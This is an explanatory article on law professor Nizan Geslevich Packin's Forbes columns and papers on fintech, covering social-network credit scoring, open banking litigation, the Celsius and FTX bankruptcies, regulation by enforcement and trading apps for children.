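# Nizan Geslevich Packin's Forbes columns on fintech, crypto and AI in finance

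## Packin and her Forbes columns since 2018

Nizan Geslevich Packin is a law professor who studies financial regulation and the technology used in finance. She teaches at the City University of New York's Zicklin School of Business, at Baruch College, and at the University of Haifa. In November 2018 she began writing opinion columns for the Forbes website. Many concern fintech, meaning financial services delivered through new software, often by firms that are not banks. Her subjects include credit scoring, customers' bank data, cryptocurrency, securities trading by children, automated investment advice and artificial intelligence.

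The columns are closely related to her academic work. Baruch College writes that she "regularly publishes parts of her studies" in them, and several share a subject, or even a title, with a law review article.

### From bankruptcy practice to fintech

Packin studied law and economics at Haifa, finishing in 2005, and clerked for Justice Salim Joubran at Israel's Supreme Court. She earned a master's degree in law from Columbia in 2007. While in New York, she worked for federal judge Jack Weinstein and interned at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law.

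Packin then spent six years in the banking and restructuring groups at Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, a large corporate law firm. According to the University of Haifa, her clients there included parties to complex cases under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it works out what its creditors will get. Restructuring work is largely about who gets paid when a firm fails, and in what order. This experience is unusual for a technology columnist and useful for covering the crypto bankruptcies of 2022.

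Packin joined Baruch's law department in 2013 and finished a doctorate under the bankruptcy scholar David Skeel at the University of Pennsylvania in 2014. She later took a post at Haifa, and her American Banker author page lists her rank there as senior lecturer.

Her first academic papers were about banks. One from 2013 argued against "living wills", the plans for their own orderly failure that large banks must write under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the 2007–08 financial crisis. In an interview with ASUH (2024), the American Society of the University of Haifa, Packin said that she moved toward technology and consumer protection as technology changed the financial industry. Two long articles she published with Yafit Lev-Aretz in 2016 reflect this shift. One is about technology companies that act as banks, and the other is about lenders that judge borrowers by their online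 social lives.

In May 2017 the two sent a submission on the second subject to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance. Packin has also advised regulators in the United States and Israel on open banking, the rules or practices that let customers send their bank data to other firms. Her columns on bank data therefore discuss policy that she has had some part in shaping.

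When ASUH asked Packin about the theme of her career, she said that technology should empower people, that companies develop it for profit, and that lawmakers, regulators and the private sector need to work out together how it can add opportunities without adding harms. Almost anyone in the field could agree with that, but she commits to particular rules in her papers.

### What a Forbes contributor is

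The University of Haifa calls Packin an "opinion columnist" for Forbes. The University of Milan's *Nizan Geslevich Packin* page and the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) use "contributor", which is more exact because Forbes contributors are outside writers who publish on its site under their own names.

A staff reporter's editors approve the story, check it before it runs and take responsibility for it afterwards. A contributor chooses the subject, argues a position and is personally responsible for the piece, which generally gets lighter editing. Readers therefore have little assurance from the Forbes name that anyone else has checked a contributor's claims. They have to rely on the writer's expertise, and Packin knows a good deal about bankruptcy and bank regulation.

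Law reviews are academic journals, and in the United States students edit most of them. A single article can run to fifty pages or more, with a footnote for nearly every claim, and often takes a year to publish. A column can come out in days. Packin's piece on the crypto exchange FTX, for example, is dated 17 November 2022, six days after the company filed for bankruptcy. But a short column has little room for case law or for the best opposing arguments.

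### The body of columns

The University of Haifa lists 20 Forbes pieces with exact dates, from 16 November 2018 to 23 June 2023. Baruch College adds seven from 2023 and 2024, the latest dated 25 October 2024. That makes 27 in six years, or four to five a year. The busiest years were 2020 and 2024, with six each. Five of the pieces have co-authors, all named in Baruch's list and none in Haifa's.

Three more pieces from 2024 are harder to place. Baruch gives their titles but no outlet:

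- *Generative AI Under Attack: Flowbreaking Exploits Trigger Data Leaks*
- *Goodbye Junk Fees, Hello Transparency: CFPB Curbs Overdraft Fees*
- *AI Agents And Chatbots Adoption: Impacting U.S. Elections And Society*

The three pieces listed without an outlet may well be Forbes columns too. Baruch lists another piece, on lawsuits against decentralized finance, twice, once with Forbes as the outlet and once with none, so a missing outlet is weak evidence that a piece ran elsewhere. The count of 27 excludes these three.

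Neither university lists a Forbes column from 2025 or 2026. Baruch College's *Media Coverage*, a log of its faculty in the press that runs to April 2026, has none from those years either. It does list articles Packin wrote in 2025 for Bloomberg Tax, on Google's advertising business, and for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, on memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies), prediction markets and venture capital. The log also omits five of her six Forbes columns from 2024, so the lack of later entries is only weak evidence that she stopped writing for Forbes.

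Judging by their titles, five of the 27 columns deal with credit scoring or customers' financial data, eight with crypto or the protection of children, and three with automation and AI. The other eleven fall outside these groups. The titles, dates and co-authors show what she wrote about and when, but her papers are a better record of what she argued.

### Banks, antitrust, compliance and venture capital

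Several of those eleven date from the pandemic. *We Need Ethical Banking In The Era Of COVID-19* appeared on 25 April 2020, and the Wisconsin Law Review published her article on the same subject, *In Too-Big-To-Fail We Trust*, that year. ("Too big to fail" describes a bank so large that a government will rescue it rather than let its collapse spread.) Two other columns from 2020 discussed fintech's role in the crisis, one in April on helping to restart the economy and one in December on how a vaccine would affect fintech startups. In May 2021 she wrote again about banks and their effect on society. In a 2022 article, she and Srinivas Nippani proposed a "ranking season" for commercial banks to combat discrimination against consumers.

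Packin's first Forbes column, in November 2018, was about antitrust. Its title began *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* and went on to suggest that the large technology companies might still be headed for a breakup. She returned to antitrust with Anat Alon-Beck in a December 2020 question-and-answer piece and in a 2024 column that combined it with "shadow governance". Packin and Alon-Beck had been studying board observers, who attend a company's board meetings without a vote. By October 2024 Packin had also written for Bloomberg that a Google breakup would frustrate users. This need not contradict the 2018 column, because its title suggests only that regulators might pursue a breakup, not that they should.

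Compliance software, or "regtech", helps firms follow regulations, for example by screening payments for signs of money laundering. Packin published a law review article on it in 2018, and in a February 2019 Forbes column she asked whether it was the answer to problems of corporate governance and risk management. She later wrote with John Bagby about using such tools to shorten "regulatory lag", the delay between the appearance of a new kind of business and the rules for it.

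The column on venture capital, *When VCs Benefit From FDIC Funds*, came out on 23 June 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but three months before the column, US authorities had protected every deposit at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, including the large uninsured balances of startups and their investors. In August, Packin and Nippani argued in American Banker that regulators should have a formal duty to police banks' "conduct risk", the danger that a bank's own behavior harms customers or markets. A Forbes column in January 2024 applied the idea to commercial real estate.

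### Which came first, the column or the paper

Five of the columns have an obvious academic counterpart. The table pairs each column with its counterpart and gives the earliest related talk for which Baruch lists a believable date.

| Subject | Earliest dated talk | Forbes column | Law review paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit judgments from online social information ("social credit") | October 2015 | 13 December 2019 | *Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, 2016 |
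| Robo-advisers (software that gives investment advice) | March 2018 | 18 December 2018 | *Consumer Finance and AI: The Death of Second Opinions?*, 2020 |
| Data aggregation (collecting customers' account data for other apps) | June 2019 | 27 January 2020 | *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!*, 2020 volume, dated 2021 |
| Securities trading by children | None | 8 June 2021 | *Financial Inclusion Gone Wrong*, 2023 |
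| Paying extra to reach a human | None | 22 May 2023 | *Paywalling Humans*, 2025 |

In four of the five pairs, the column appeared before the paper, by roughly one to two years. The exception was social credit, where the column came more than three years after the paper. Some of the columns may therefore have been closer to first public drafts than to popular summaries of finished research.

The print dates don't show which text she wrote first, because law reviews are slow and scholars present their drafts long before publication. Packin gave a talk titled *In Big Data Algorithms We Trust* at New York Law School in March 2018, nine months before the robo-adviser column. By October 2019 the talk had the subtitle *The Death of the Second Opinion*, which is nearly identical to the subtitle of the 2020 paper. In between, she also wrote about automated advice for the Wall Street Journal. The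 data aggregation paper was also being presented at conferences seven months before its column. Baruch lists talks related to the columns on children's trading and on paid access to humans but gives no dates, so an earlier public version of either argument is possible but unproven.

Some of Baruch's dates for Packin's talks appear to be wrong. It lists a presentation on decentralized credit scores at the Wharton School in April 2026, two years after the resulting paper came out, and a campus event about ChatGPT in March 2026 that almost certainly took place years earlier. Several talks from 2020 and 2021 are listed under 31 December 2021, apparently a default date, with the actual month in brackets. The dates for the columns have smaller discrepancies. For example, Baruch dates the social credit column to 2020, while Haifa dates it to 13 December 2019. Haifa's exact dates look more reliable,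 and they match Baruch's own press log for most of the columns that appear in both.

All this affects how much foresight to credit her with. Social credit is the subject with the longest history. Packin and Lev-Aretz presented the idea at New York University in October 2015, published the paper in 2016, wrote an opinion piece for American Banker that June under the headline *Don't Let Facebook Likes Sway Credit Decisions*, and made their submission to the CFPB in 2017. The Forbes column followed at the end of 2019, four years after she first gave the warning. All five appearances go back to one piece of research, so they don't count as separate findings.

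## Credit scores from personal data and control of bank records

Most American lenders judge applicants partly by their credit scores, which are calculated from their records of borrowing and repaying. People who have borrowed little may have no usable record. In 2015 the CFPB counted about 26 million Americans without a credit record and another 19.4 million whose records could not be scored. Lenders that want these customers turn to alternative data, which is information from outside the traditional credit file, such as phone bills. Packin's column of 13 December 2019, *Social Credit: Much More Than Your Traditional Financial Credit Score Data*, discusses a more contentious kind, data from people's activity on social networks.

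Packin and Lev-Aretz, in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* (2016), give the full argument about social credit. (The Chinese government's scheme of the same name has a wider purpose, to influence how citizens behave.)

### From friends list to loan decision

Their main example is Lenddo, a startup based in Hong Kong. Applicants gave Lenddo access to their social media accounts, and it used the data to calculate a score that determined whether they got a loan and on what terms. Companies across the industry used data such as the number and strength of a person's social ties, her friends' finances, her messages and tagged photos, her education and her phone's location. Kreditech, a German lender, advertised a formula with 20,000 data points.

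The software looks for details that correlated with repayment or default among earlier borrowers, and nobody has to explain why the correlation exists. The head of FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, said that how often people write "wasted" in their profiles has some value in predicting whether they will repay.

A patent that Facebook obtained in 2015 describes a much simpler rule. The lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's connections and rejects her if the average is below a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 620 and she has five friends, with scores of 700, 680, 600, 560 and 520. The average is 612, so the lender rejects her, however well she has paid her own bills. If she unfriends the person with the 520 score, the average rises to 635 and her application goes ahead.

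The paper centers on that incentive. Packin and Lev-Aretz expect sensible borrowers to drop friends who have gone bankrupt or live in poor neighborhoods, and expect this sorting to spread offline. Poorer people would then lose the acquaintances most likely to tell them about a job. Staying off social networks may not help, because a lender can take a missing profile as a sign the applicant has something to hide.

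The applicant agreed to the search and may get a cheaper loan from it, but her friends posted for other friends and never agreed to help a lender rate anyone. At Lenddo, her default could also lower their scores. Packin and Lev-Aretz call the harm to friends a "derivative" privacy harm and consider it worse than the harm to the applicant. They concede that their argument would weaken if social credit became common, because it depends on what people expect to happen to their information, and people would come to expect this use.

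The prediction about friendships is the more speculative part. The paper has good evidence that people tidy their profiles for colleges and employers, but none that borrowers had begun to drop poorer friends. Lenders were also already dropping plans to use social data as regulators balked, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2016. Lenddo had stopped lending to sell its scoring to other companies, and LendUp, a US lender that had experimented with social data, said it kept the data out of its lending decisions because the law was unclear. A 2015 study by Yanhao Wei and colleagues, which Packin and Lev-Aretz cite, had found that network data had an ambiguous effect on the accuracy of scores.

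Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, still list social media activity among the data used in automated credit decisions, along with college grades and the time of day at which someone applies. It is hard to say how common the use of social media data is. In a 2024 paper, Packin and Lev-Aretz write that marketplace lenders now commonly use social network information and browsing history, but much of the support they cite is their own 2016 article and the Forbes column.

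### Bias without intent

None of the 27 Forbes titles is specifically about bias in lending, so the argument about it comes from the papers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from using race, sex, religion and several other traits in credit decisions. A formula can obey that rule and still infer race from other data, such as zip codes. According to the 2016 paper, Black and Latino customers were far more likely to access their bank accounts by phone than through a web browser, and researchers had predicted traits including ethnicity from Facebook "likes" with 80 to 90 percent accuracy.

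Friends are an especially good stand-in for race and class, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Federal Reserve researchers have found that Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average than white and Asian Americans. A rule like the one in Facebook's patent would let that gap affect decisions about applicants whose own records are spotless.

The legal term for this problem is disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A lender can usually defend the practice by showing a real business need, unless a less harmful alternative would work as well. Packin and Lev-Aretz doubt that the doctrine can control social credit. They write that ordinary credit scores have had unequal effects for years without much reform, and that a borrower would need code and records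 that companies protect as trade secrets to find bias in an algorithm.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because disparate impact concerns results. The paper notes a 2015 Supreme Court decision that let plaintiffs in housing cases begin with statistics and no proof of intent. A borrower can show that a lender rejects one group more often without seeing the source code, but she needs to know what happened to the other applicants. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex.

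In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues examined the effects of such a ban by using a large public data set from a fintech lender to build credit models under different legal regimes and comparing how each treated women and men. Models built without gender discriminated substantially more than models that could use it, and were slightly less profitable. This supports the claim that bias can remain after a trait is removed from the data. But machine learning models, the kind Packin and Lev-Aretz worry about, were less discriminatory than traditional statistical ones. The study simulated decisions on gender and did not test friends lists or race, so it is more relevant to Packin and Lev-Aretz's general distrust of algorithms than to social credit.

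Federal policy has since become less favorable to borrowers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That November the CFPB proposed to rewrite Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, so that the Act would no longer cover disparate impact. The 2015 Supreme Court decision rests on the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB cannot change by rule. Under the proposal, mortgage applicants would therefore keep a federal claim that applicants for personal loans would lose, and personal loans are where lenders tried social credit. Packin and Lev-Aretz thought the doctrine too weak to deal with social credit in 2016, when it had far more official support.

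### The right to be unnetworked

Their own remedy is a ban on the input. Lenders could not obtain or use social information to judge creditworthiness, with five exceptions:

- a friend or relative's promise to guarantee the loan;
- information the lender needs in order to comply with another law;
- special programs, under a written plan, for people with little or no credit history;
- the prevention or detection of fraud;
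- an applicant's documented request that the lender consider it, which must not count against her.

A lender that received social information without asking for it would not break the rule, but could use it only under one of these exceptions. It could never use or store information about an applicant's contacts separately from the applicant's own. Despite its name, the right also protects people who use social networks, since its purpose is to let people choose their friends without a financial penalty.

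Packin and Lev-Aretz take US law on medical information as their model. A terminal illness plainly affects the chance of repayment, yet Congress restricted lenders' use of medical records. The comparison is a good one because Packin and Lev-Aretz accept that social data may also predict repayment, but argue that some accurate predictions do society too much harm.

The last exception could undo much of the rule. If the applicants with the most impressive profiles ask lenders to consider those profiles, the applicants who don't ask will be riskier on average. A lender could then raise its standard rate without drawing a conclusion about any individual who didn't ask. Packin and Lev-Aretz describe this process elsewhere in the paper and call it unraveling. They reply that a narrow exception would not set a new baseline, but the exception doesn't limit how many people may ask.

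Excluding data also hurts people with thin credit files. In 2015 FICO introduced a score that used phone and utility bills, property and other public records. It could rate about 15 million of the 53 million Americans who lacked enough data for a traditional score. A score is a first step toward getting credit, though it doesn't guarantee approval. Block, which owns Cash App, similarly argues for judging borrowers by how they behave over time. According to PYMNTS's *Block Says Traditional Credit Scores Shut Out 100 Million Americans*, Block's services have provided more than $200 billion in credit. That figure comes from the company and doesn't show how many of the borrowers a bank would have refused.

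Bills and spending records, though, are evidence of how a person handles her own money, and the right to be unnetworked would mostly not restrict their use. The strongest evidence for alternative data therefore doesn't support using data about people's friends.

### Credit scores on a blockchain

Packin and Lev-Aretz returned to credit scoring in 2024 with two papers on decentralized finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, make loans without a bank. Borrowers appear only as wallets, which are accounts identified by a string of characters, so a lender can't easily pursue someone who disappears. DeFi programs therefore usually require collateral worth more than the loan. A borrower might have to lock up $150 in one cryptocurrency to borrow $100 in another. If the collateral falls too far in value, the program sells it.

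This shuts out anyone without assets, which conflicts with the movement's promise to open up finance. Some firms responded with credit scores. *Crypto-Native Credit Score* (Packin and Lev-Aretz, 2024) examines scores that use only blockchain activity, including loan repayments, trades, votes on how a lending program should run, digital collectibles and gaming transactions. Spectral, a scoring firm, also counted the age of a wallet and how often its owner had lost collateral in a forced sale. Centic, another scoring firm, planned to add data from outside the blockchain, mostly from social networks.

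Packin and Lev-Aretz's second paper, *Decentralized credit scoring* (2024), covers scores that already mix the two. It focuses on "oracles", the algorithms that feed outside information to a blockchain program. The program acts on whatever it receives, so an error in a credit report can lead to an automatic decision with no loan officer to notice the mistake.

People whom banks have ignored could build a credit record and eventually borrow more than they can pledge as collateral. But they first have to borrow to build that record, and without one they can borrow only against collateral worth more than the loan. They may have to buy volatile cryptocurrency to use as collateral. If its price drops, they lose the collateral and damage their credit record. A secured credit card also requires a deposit from people with no credit history, but that deposit is in dollars, while cryptocurrency can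 lose half its value in a month.

Lending programs charge borrowers fees, and the depositors who supply the money earn interest. RociFi and Telefy issued the scores and ran the loans, which gave them a reason to reward more borrowing. Telefy also promised higher scores to users who held its own coin. Such a score partly measures how good a customer someone is, rather than how likely she is to repay.

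Packin and Lev-Aretz call the pattern potential predatory lending and place it in a long history of lenders selling bad loans to Black and Hispanic communities that banks had underserved. The incentive they describe is plausible, but their evidence of actual losses comes mainly from centralized crypto companies such as FTX and Celsius, which did not collapse because of blockchain credit scores. They also say that many people from these communities chose such companies because DeFi was too technical, which suggests that few of them had a blockchain credit score. Prestare, one of the scoring firms they discuss, had closed before the paper came out.

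A more basic problem, which the authors acknowledge, is that a borrower can leave a wallet with a bad history out of her application, or default and start again with a new one. They want the CFPB to oversee the scores, but US lending and credit reporting laws are written for identifiable organizations, and it is unclear whether a program governed by its users counts as one.

### Who controls bank records

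Bank accounts are the other large source of alternative data. Earnest, a US lender discussed in the 2016 paper, looked at applicants' social network data and used the software company Intuit as a data aggregator to fetch their account information. Packin wrote Forbes columns on the control of bank records in April 2019, January 2020, July 2021 and October 2024.

When a customer installs a budgeting app, it asks her to choose her bank and opens a window that usually belongs to an aggregator. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Aggregators* lists Finicity, MX Technologies and Plaid as examples. In the older method, screen scraping, she types in her bank password, and the aggregator logs in as her and copies what it finds. In the newer one, she logs in at the bank itself, which gives the aggregator a digital key that can be limited to reading certain data. The aggregator then puts her transactions into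 a standard format and sends them to the app.

She probably couldn't say what she agreed to. She knows the app's name but may never have heard of the aggregator, which may keep a copy of her records. With screen scraping, a company she didn't choose may also hold her password. If money later goes missing from her account, the bank can blame the aggregator, the aggregator can blame the app, and both can point out that she gave them permission. In their Kansas City Fed briefing, Alcazar and Hayashi (2022) name data security, privacy and competition as the main concerns about aggregators.

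Banks have cited these dangers to justify blocking aggregators, even when customers want to share their data. They say that apps collect more data than they need, store it badly and sell it. Packin (2020), in *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!*, replies that banks also want to keep their customers and their competitive advantage, and to avoid liability for losses. Both can be true, because a stolen password can harm customers whatever the bank's motives.

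Packin considers two remedies. One is Australia's single consumer right to have data moved between institutions. The other is to regulate aggregators as gatekeepers, much like credit rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds. In both industries, a whole market relies on a few private companies that most customers never see. The comparison is imperfect because rating agencies sell opinions while aggregators carry other people's records, so rules written for rating agencies would need substantial changes to fit aggregators.

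Her concern about concentration has held up well. Visa agreed to buy Plaid in January 2020, the month of her second column on the subject, and dropped the deal a year later after the Justice Department sued to block it. Awrey and Macey, two other law professors, argue that Plaid already dominates the market and that aggregators could become a new kind of too-big-to-fail institution.

### The open banking rule in court

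Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic records of their accounts. JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Data Aggregation* explains that this right covers transactions, costs and usage but exempts some material, such as confidential commercial information and data that banks collect to prevent fraud. *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* identified the gap in the law that later mattered most, which was that it was unclear whether the right extends to companies that collect the data with a customer's permission.

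On 22 October 2024 the CFPB issued an open banking rule that requires banks to send a customer's data, for free, to third parties she has authorized. Those companies may collect and use only what they reasonably need for the service she asked for, and must renew her permission every year. On paper, these limits deal with much of the consent problem. An article in The Sling, a competition policy site, addresses security, pointing out that a bank can still run its normal fraud review when it receives a request.

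The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, sued the same day in federal court in Kentucky, together with the state's bankers association and a local bank. The Southwest Public Policy Institute's *1033 Error* (2025) makes the legal case against the rule most bluntly, arguing that Section 1033 never mentions aggregators and does not oblige banks to share data with commercial third parties or to do so for free. This is accurate but incomplete. Dodd-Frank defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, so the dispute is largely over whether a budgeting app fits that description.

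Under the Trump administration, the CFPB reversed its position and told the court in May 2025 that its own rule was unlawful. In July it decided to rewrite the rule instead of abandoning it. It then asked for public comment on who counts as a representative, whether banks may charge, and how to handle security and privacy. In October 2025 the judge barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite. The largest banks originally had until 1 April 2026 to comply.

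In the summer of 2025, before the question of cost was settled, JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that it would charge them for access to customers' data. Plaid had agreed to pay by September.

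## Crypto failures and trading by children

The crypto bankruptcies of 2022 left customers unsure whether they owned the assets in their accounts. Packin wrote three Forbes columns on crypto that year, covering enforcement in February, bankruptcy in July and the exchange FTX in November. The University of Haifa lists no academic paper by her on crypto bankruptcy.

### Why customers became unsecured creditors

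*Bankruptcy and Crypto* came out on 15 July 2022, two days after the crypto lender Celsius filed for Chapter 11. Celsius had paid interest to customers who deposited cryptocurrency in its "Earn" accounts, and it lent and invested their coins.

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors share what it owns in a fixed order. A lender with a claim on a particular asset, as a mortgage lender has on a house, gets the value of that asset. The company then pays certain priority debts, including the costs of the bankruptcy. Unsecured creditors, who have no claim on any particular asset, divide what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Celsius's customers could take their coins back if the company was merely holding them, but if it owned the coins, the customers were unsecured creditors.

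In January 2023 the bankruptcy court in New York ruled that Celsius owned cryptocurrency its customers had deposited. The ruling covered about 600,000 accounts holding $4.2 billion, according to Bromley, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Hot Off the Blockchain*, a set of conference materials for bankruptcy lawyers. Customers had clicked to accept terms of use that transferred ownership to Celsius "in every sense and for all purposes." The judge held that these terms were clear and formed a binding contract. Graham, in *Roundup*, a summary for Harvard Law School's Bankruptcy Roundtable, notes that customers could still raise individual defenses and that the ruling did not cover Celsius's "Custody" and "Borrow" accounts.

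Bank depositors are also creditors of their bank, because the bank owns the cash and owes them a balance. This rarely matters to them because the FDIC insures most deposits, but nobody insured the Earn accounts.

The outcome can depend on the contract. In August 2022 the court handling the bankruptcy of Voyager, another crypto lender, let customers withdraw cash that an outside bank held for their benefit. Coinbase, a large US exchange, had revised its user agreement that June to place accounts under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a part of state commercial law that protects customers' holdings from a custodian's other creditors.

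Even a customer with a good contract may have to trace her coins through a common pool. Suppose a platform holds 10 coins in trust for her, lets the pool fall to 3 and later refills it to 20. Courts generally let her take back only 3, because the other 17 came from somewhere else. She is an unsecured creditor for the 7 she is still owed.

### What FTX customers recovered

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after its executives misused customers' money. Under its terms, unlike those of Celsius, customers kept ownership of their coins. This was little help, because the exchange held only about 0.1 percent of the bitcoin that customers believed it had.

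Bankruptcy courts normally fix claims in dollars as of the filing date. For a customer with one bitcoin on FTX, the numbers were roughly these:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of one bitcoin at the filing date, which became her claim | $16,871 |
| Payment at about 118 percent of the claim, including interest | $19,900 |
| Price of one bitcoin when payments to small creditors began in February 2025 | $95,000 |
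| Share of a bitcoin that the payment could buy | 21 percent |

The court approved FTX's repayment plan in October 2024. The company expected 98 percent of its creditors, those owed $50,000 or less, to receive about 118 percent of their claims. So most customers got all their money back with interest, although this customer lost nearly four-fifths of her bitcoin.

The rule makes sense because FTX owed some customers bitcoin, others dollars and others coins that had become nearly worthless, and it had to divide one pool among all of them. If bitcoin claims had grown with the price, their holders could have taken a larger share of that pool, leaving less for people who had kept dollars on the exchange. A fixed claim also protects bitcoin holders when the price falls, but here it meant that customers who thought they owned an investment missed more than two years of its gains.

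### A plan for failure

Packin's FTX column was titled *FTX Is On Fire, But Where Is Its "Break The Glass" Plan?* Large banks already have living wills. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) explains that these plans must show how a bank could go through bankruptcy without endangering the wider financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If they find one not credible, they can make the bank hold more capital, limit its growth or make it sell parts of its business, according to an essay from the Richmond Fed.

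In April 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Michel (2016), in *Pull the Plug on 'Living Wills' for Banks*, treated this as a failure of the policy. The rejections could equally mean that the reviewers were doing their job, since a process that approved every plan would be of little use.

The title of Packin's 2013 paper, *The Case Against the Dodd-Frank Act's Living Wills*, is compatible with the title of the FTX column. Someone can object to how Dodd-Frank handles failure plans and still think a company with billions of dollars of customers' money should have one.

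A written plan would probably not have done much for FTX, because any living will the company produced would have been largely inaccurate. *The Enron man in charge of restructuring FTX has one big takeaway* (Roberts, 2022), published the same day as Packin's column, reported the findings of FTX's new chief executive, John Ray. The company had no accounting department and could not produce a full list of its employees. Supervisors approved payments in an online chat by replying with emojis.

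An outside review might have been more useful, because an examiner who asked which FTX company held which customers' coins would have found that nobody knew. But US bank regulators had no power to review FTX's main exchange, which operated from the Bahamas. A living will for a crypto company would also need different contents, since bank living wills are meant to protect the financial system, while FTX's customers mostly needed separate wallets and accurate records of who owned what.

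### Regulation by enforcement

*Regulation by Enforcement and Crypto Assets*, from 8 February 2022, is about regulators setting policy through lawsuits and penalties instead of rules announced beforehand. In an example six days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, and a group of states reached a $100 million settlement with the crypto lender BlockFi over interest accounts it had not registered as securities. The SEC had written no rule about such accounts, so other lenders had to work out where they stood from BlockFi's penalty.

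The main argument for acting this way is speed. Securities law is broad enough to cover new products, and a formal rule can take years. BlockFi's accounts were much like Celsius's Earn accounts, and both companies were bankrupt by the end of 2022. An agency that had waited to finish a crypto rule would have acted after the money was gone.

The drawback of regulating through enforcement is that companies learn what the law requires only when someone gets punished, and if the case settles, no court tests the agency's theory. The Voyager bankruptcy shows how vague the process can become. The SEC objected to Voyager's plan partly because a Voyager token might be a security and the buyer, Binance.US, might need to register. The judge overruled the objection, noting that it did not rest on any position the SEC had taken.

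Packin and Jabotinsky (2024), in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, compare regulation by enforcement to blacklisting, in which a government names a company and restricts dealings with it. A blacklist does harm beyond its formal terms because lenders and customers also avoid the company. The US blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO in November 2021, and within weeks news reports described it as at risk of default.

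In an interview for Zicklin News' *High-Wire Act* (2025), Packin defined a ban, by contrast, as a temporary prohibition that does not carry the same broad judgment. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted a few weeks, fits this definition, but the US ban on new equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which the paper also mentions, was neither clearly temporary nor free of judgment.

Packin and Jabotinsky worry that penalties are often too weak. If a practice earns a company $500 million and the fine is $200 million, the company is still $300 million ahead. They also worry that bans and blacklists will scare off useful innovation. They would therefore separate illegal conduct from conduct that officials merely dislike. For crimes such as money laundering, they would add penalties for the individuals responsible. For conduct that is legal but disliked, they want regulators to make expectations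 clear in advance. Packin told Zicklin News that regulators should start with lighter measures and use "sandboxes", in which companies develop products under supervision. She conceded that "sometimes there is no other way" than enforcement.

The advice to treat illegal and merely unwelcome conduct differently is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the hardest part of the crypto problem, which is that a regulator may not yet be able to tell which one it is looking at. The SEC and the companies disagreed about whether selling many of these products was illegal, and Bromley and colleagues still describe the status of crypto assets under securities law as unresolved.

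Tornado Cash, the paper's main crypto example, is a "mixer", a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted it for allegedly helping to launder more than $7 billion, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The program was still processing transactions the next day, because nobody had to keep it running. Packin and Jabotinsky had asked who has the authority to blacklist such a program. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by blacklisting code that no one owned or could change, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

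Packin also wrote a 2023 column about suing DeFi entities. A September 2024 column discusses both CryptoPunks, a collection of digital characters that people trade on a blockchain, and "code is law", the idea that whatever a program does should be final.

The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance in May. Perhaps the best argument against regulation by enforcement is that a new administration can undo the policy this way, by dropping the lawsuits. But the fate of the open banking rule suggests that formal rules are not much harder to undo.

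A statute is harder to reverse, and in July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back each coin with liquid assets, and the reserves belong to the customers. If the reserves run short in a bankruptcy, holders may get priority over other creditors. The Act would not have protected bitcoin in a Celsius Earn account. Whether a customer owns such coins still depends largely on the contract she accepted.

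### Trading apps for children

Packin's column *Securities Trading For Children: Sound Investment Education Or An Early Gambling Addiction?* appeared on 8 June 2021. Three weeks earlier, the investment company Fidelity had announced accounts in which 13- to 17-year-olds could trade stocks and funds under parental supervision. Greenlight, a startup that sells families monthly subscriptions, already offered financial services to children as young as six.

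Packin sets out her full argument in *Financial Inclusion Gone Wrong*. She accepts that apps can teach children about saving, investing and risk. Her main objection is to "gamification", the use of points, badges and competitions to keep people engaged. This works well for spelling, where more practice is the aim, but in a brokerage app it can encourage people to trade more, and frequent traders tend to lose money. Packin cites a 2016 analysis in which about 80 percent of day traders lost money over a year. In a separate survey, 12 percent of young investors said they had started because investing felt like a game.

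Packin adds that children are easier to influence through friends and social media, and that game-like features can draw them toward betting. Some games already pay players in cryptocurrency. In *Axie Infinity*, players need digital creatures called Axies, which the company Yield Guild Games lends them for a share of the players' earnings. She asks how many hours a child should be allowed to spend on what is starting to look like a job.

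The evidence for harm to children is thin. The day traders were adults, and so was Alex Kearns, whose death Packin discusses. He died by suicide at 20, believing he owed about $750,000 on the trading app Robinhood. Her comparison of digital games to hard drugs relies on a *Psychology Today* article. Packin writes that nobody had studied children, new financial services and investing together. Her argument is therefore a reasonable extension of research on screen time, advertising and adult trading, rather than a finding about teenagers with Fidelity accounts.

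Her point about parents needs less new research. Many parents already struggle to follow what their children do online, and a financial app gives them more to watch for, such as borrowing from friends or spending money to impress them. Contract law complicates the parent's role further, because minors can usually cancel a contract, but courts may refuse to let them if an adult supervised the signing. Parental approval, the main safeguard these companies offer, could therefore remove one of the child's legal protections.

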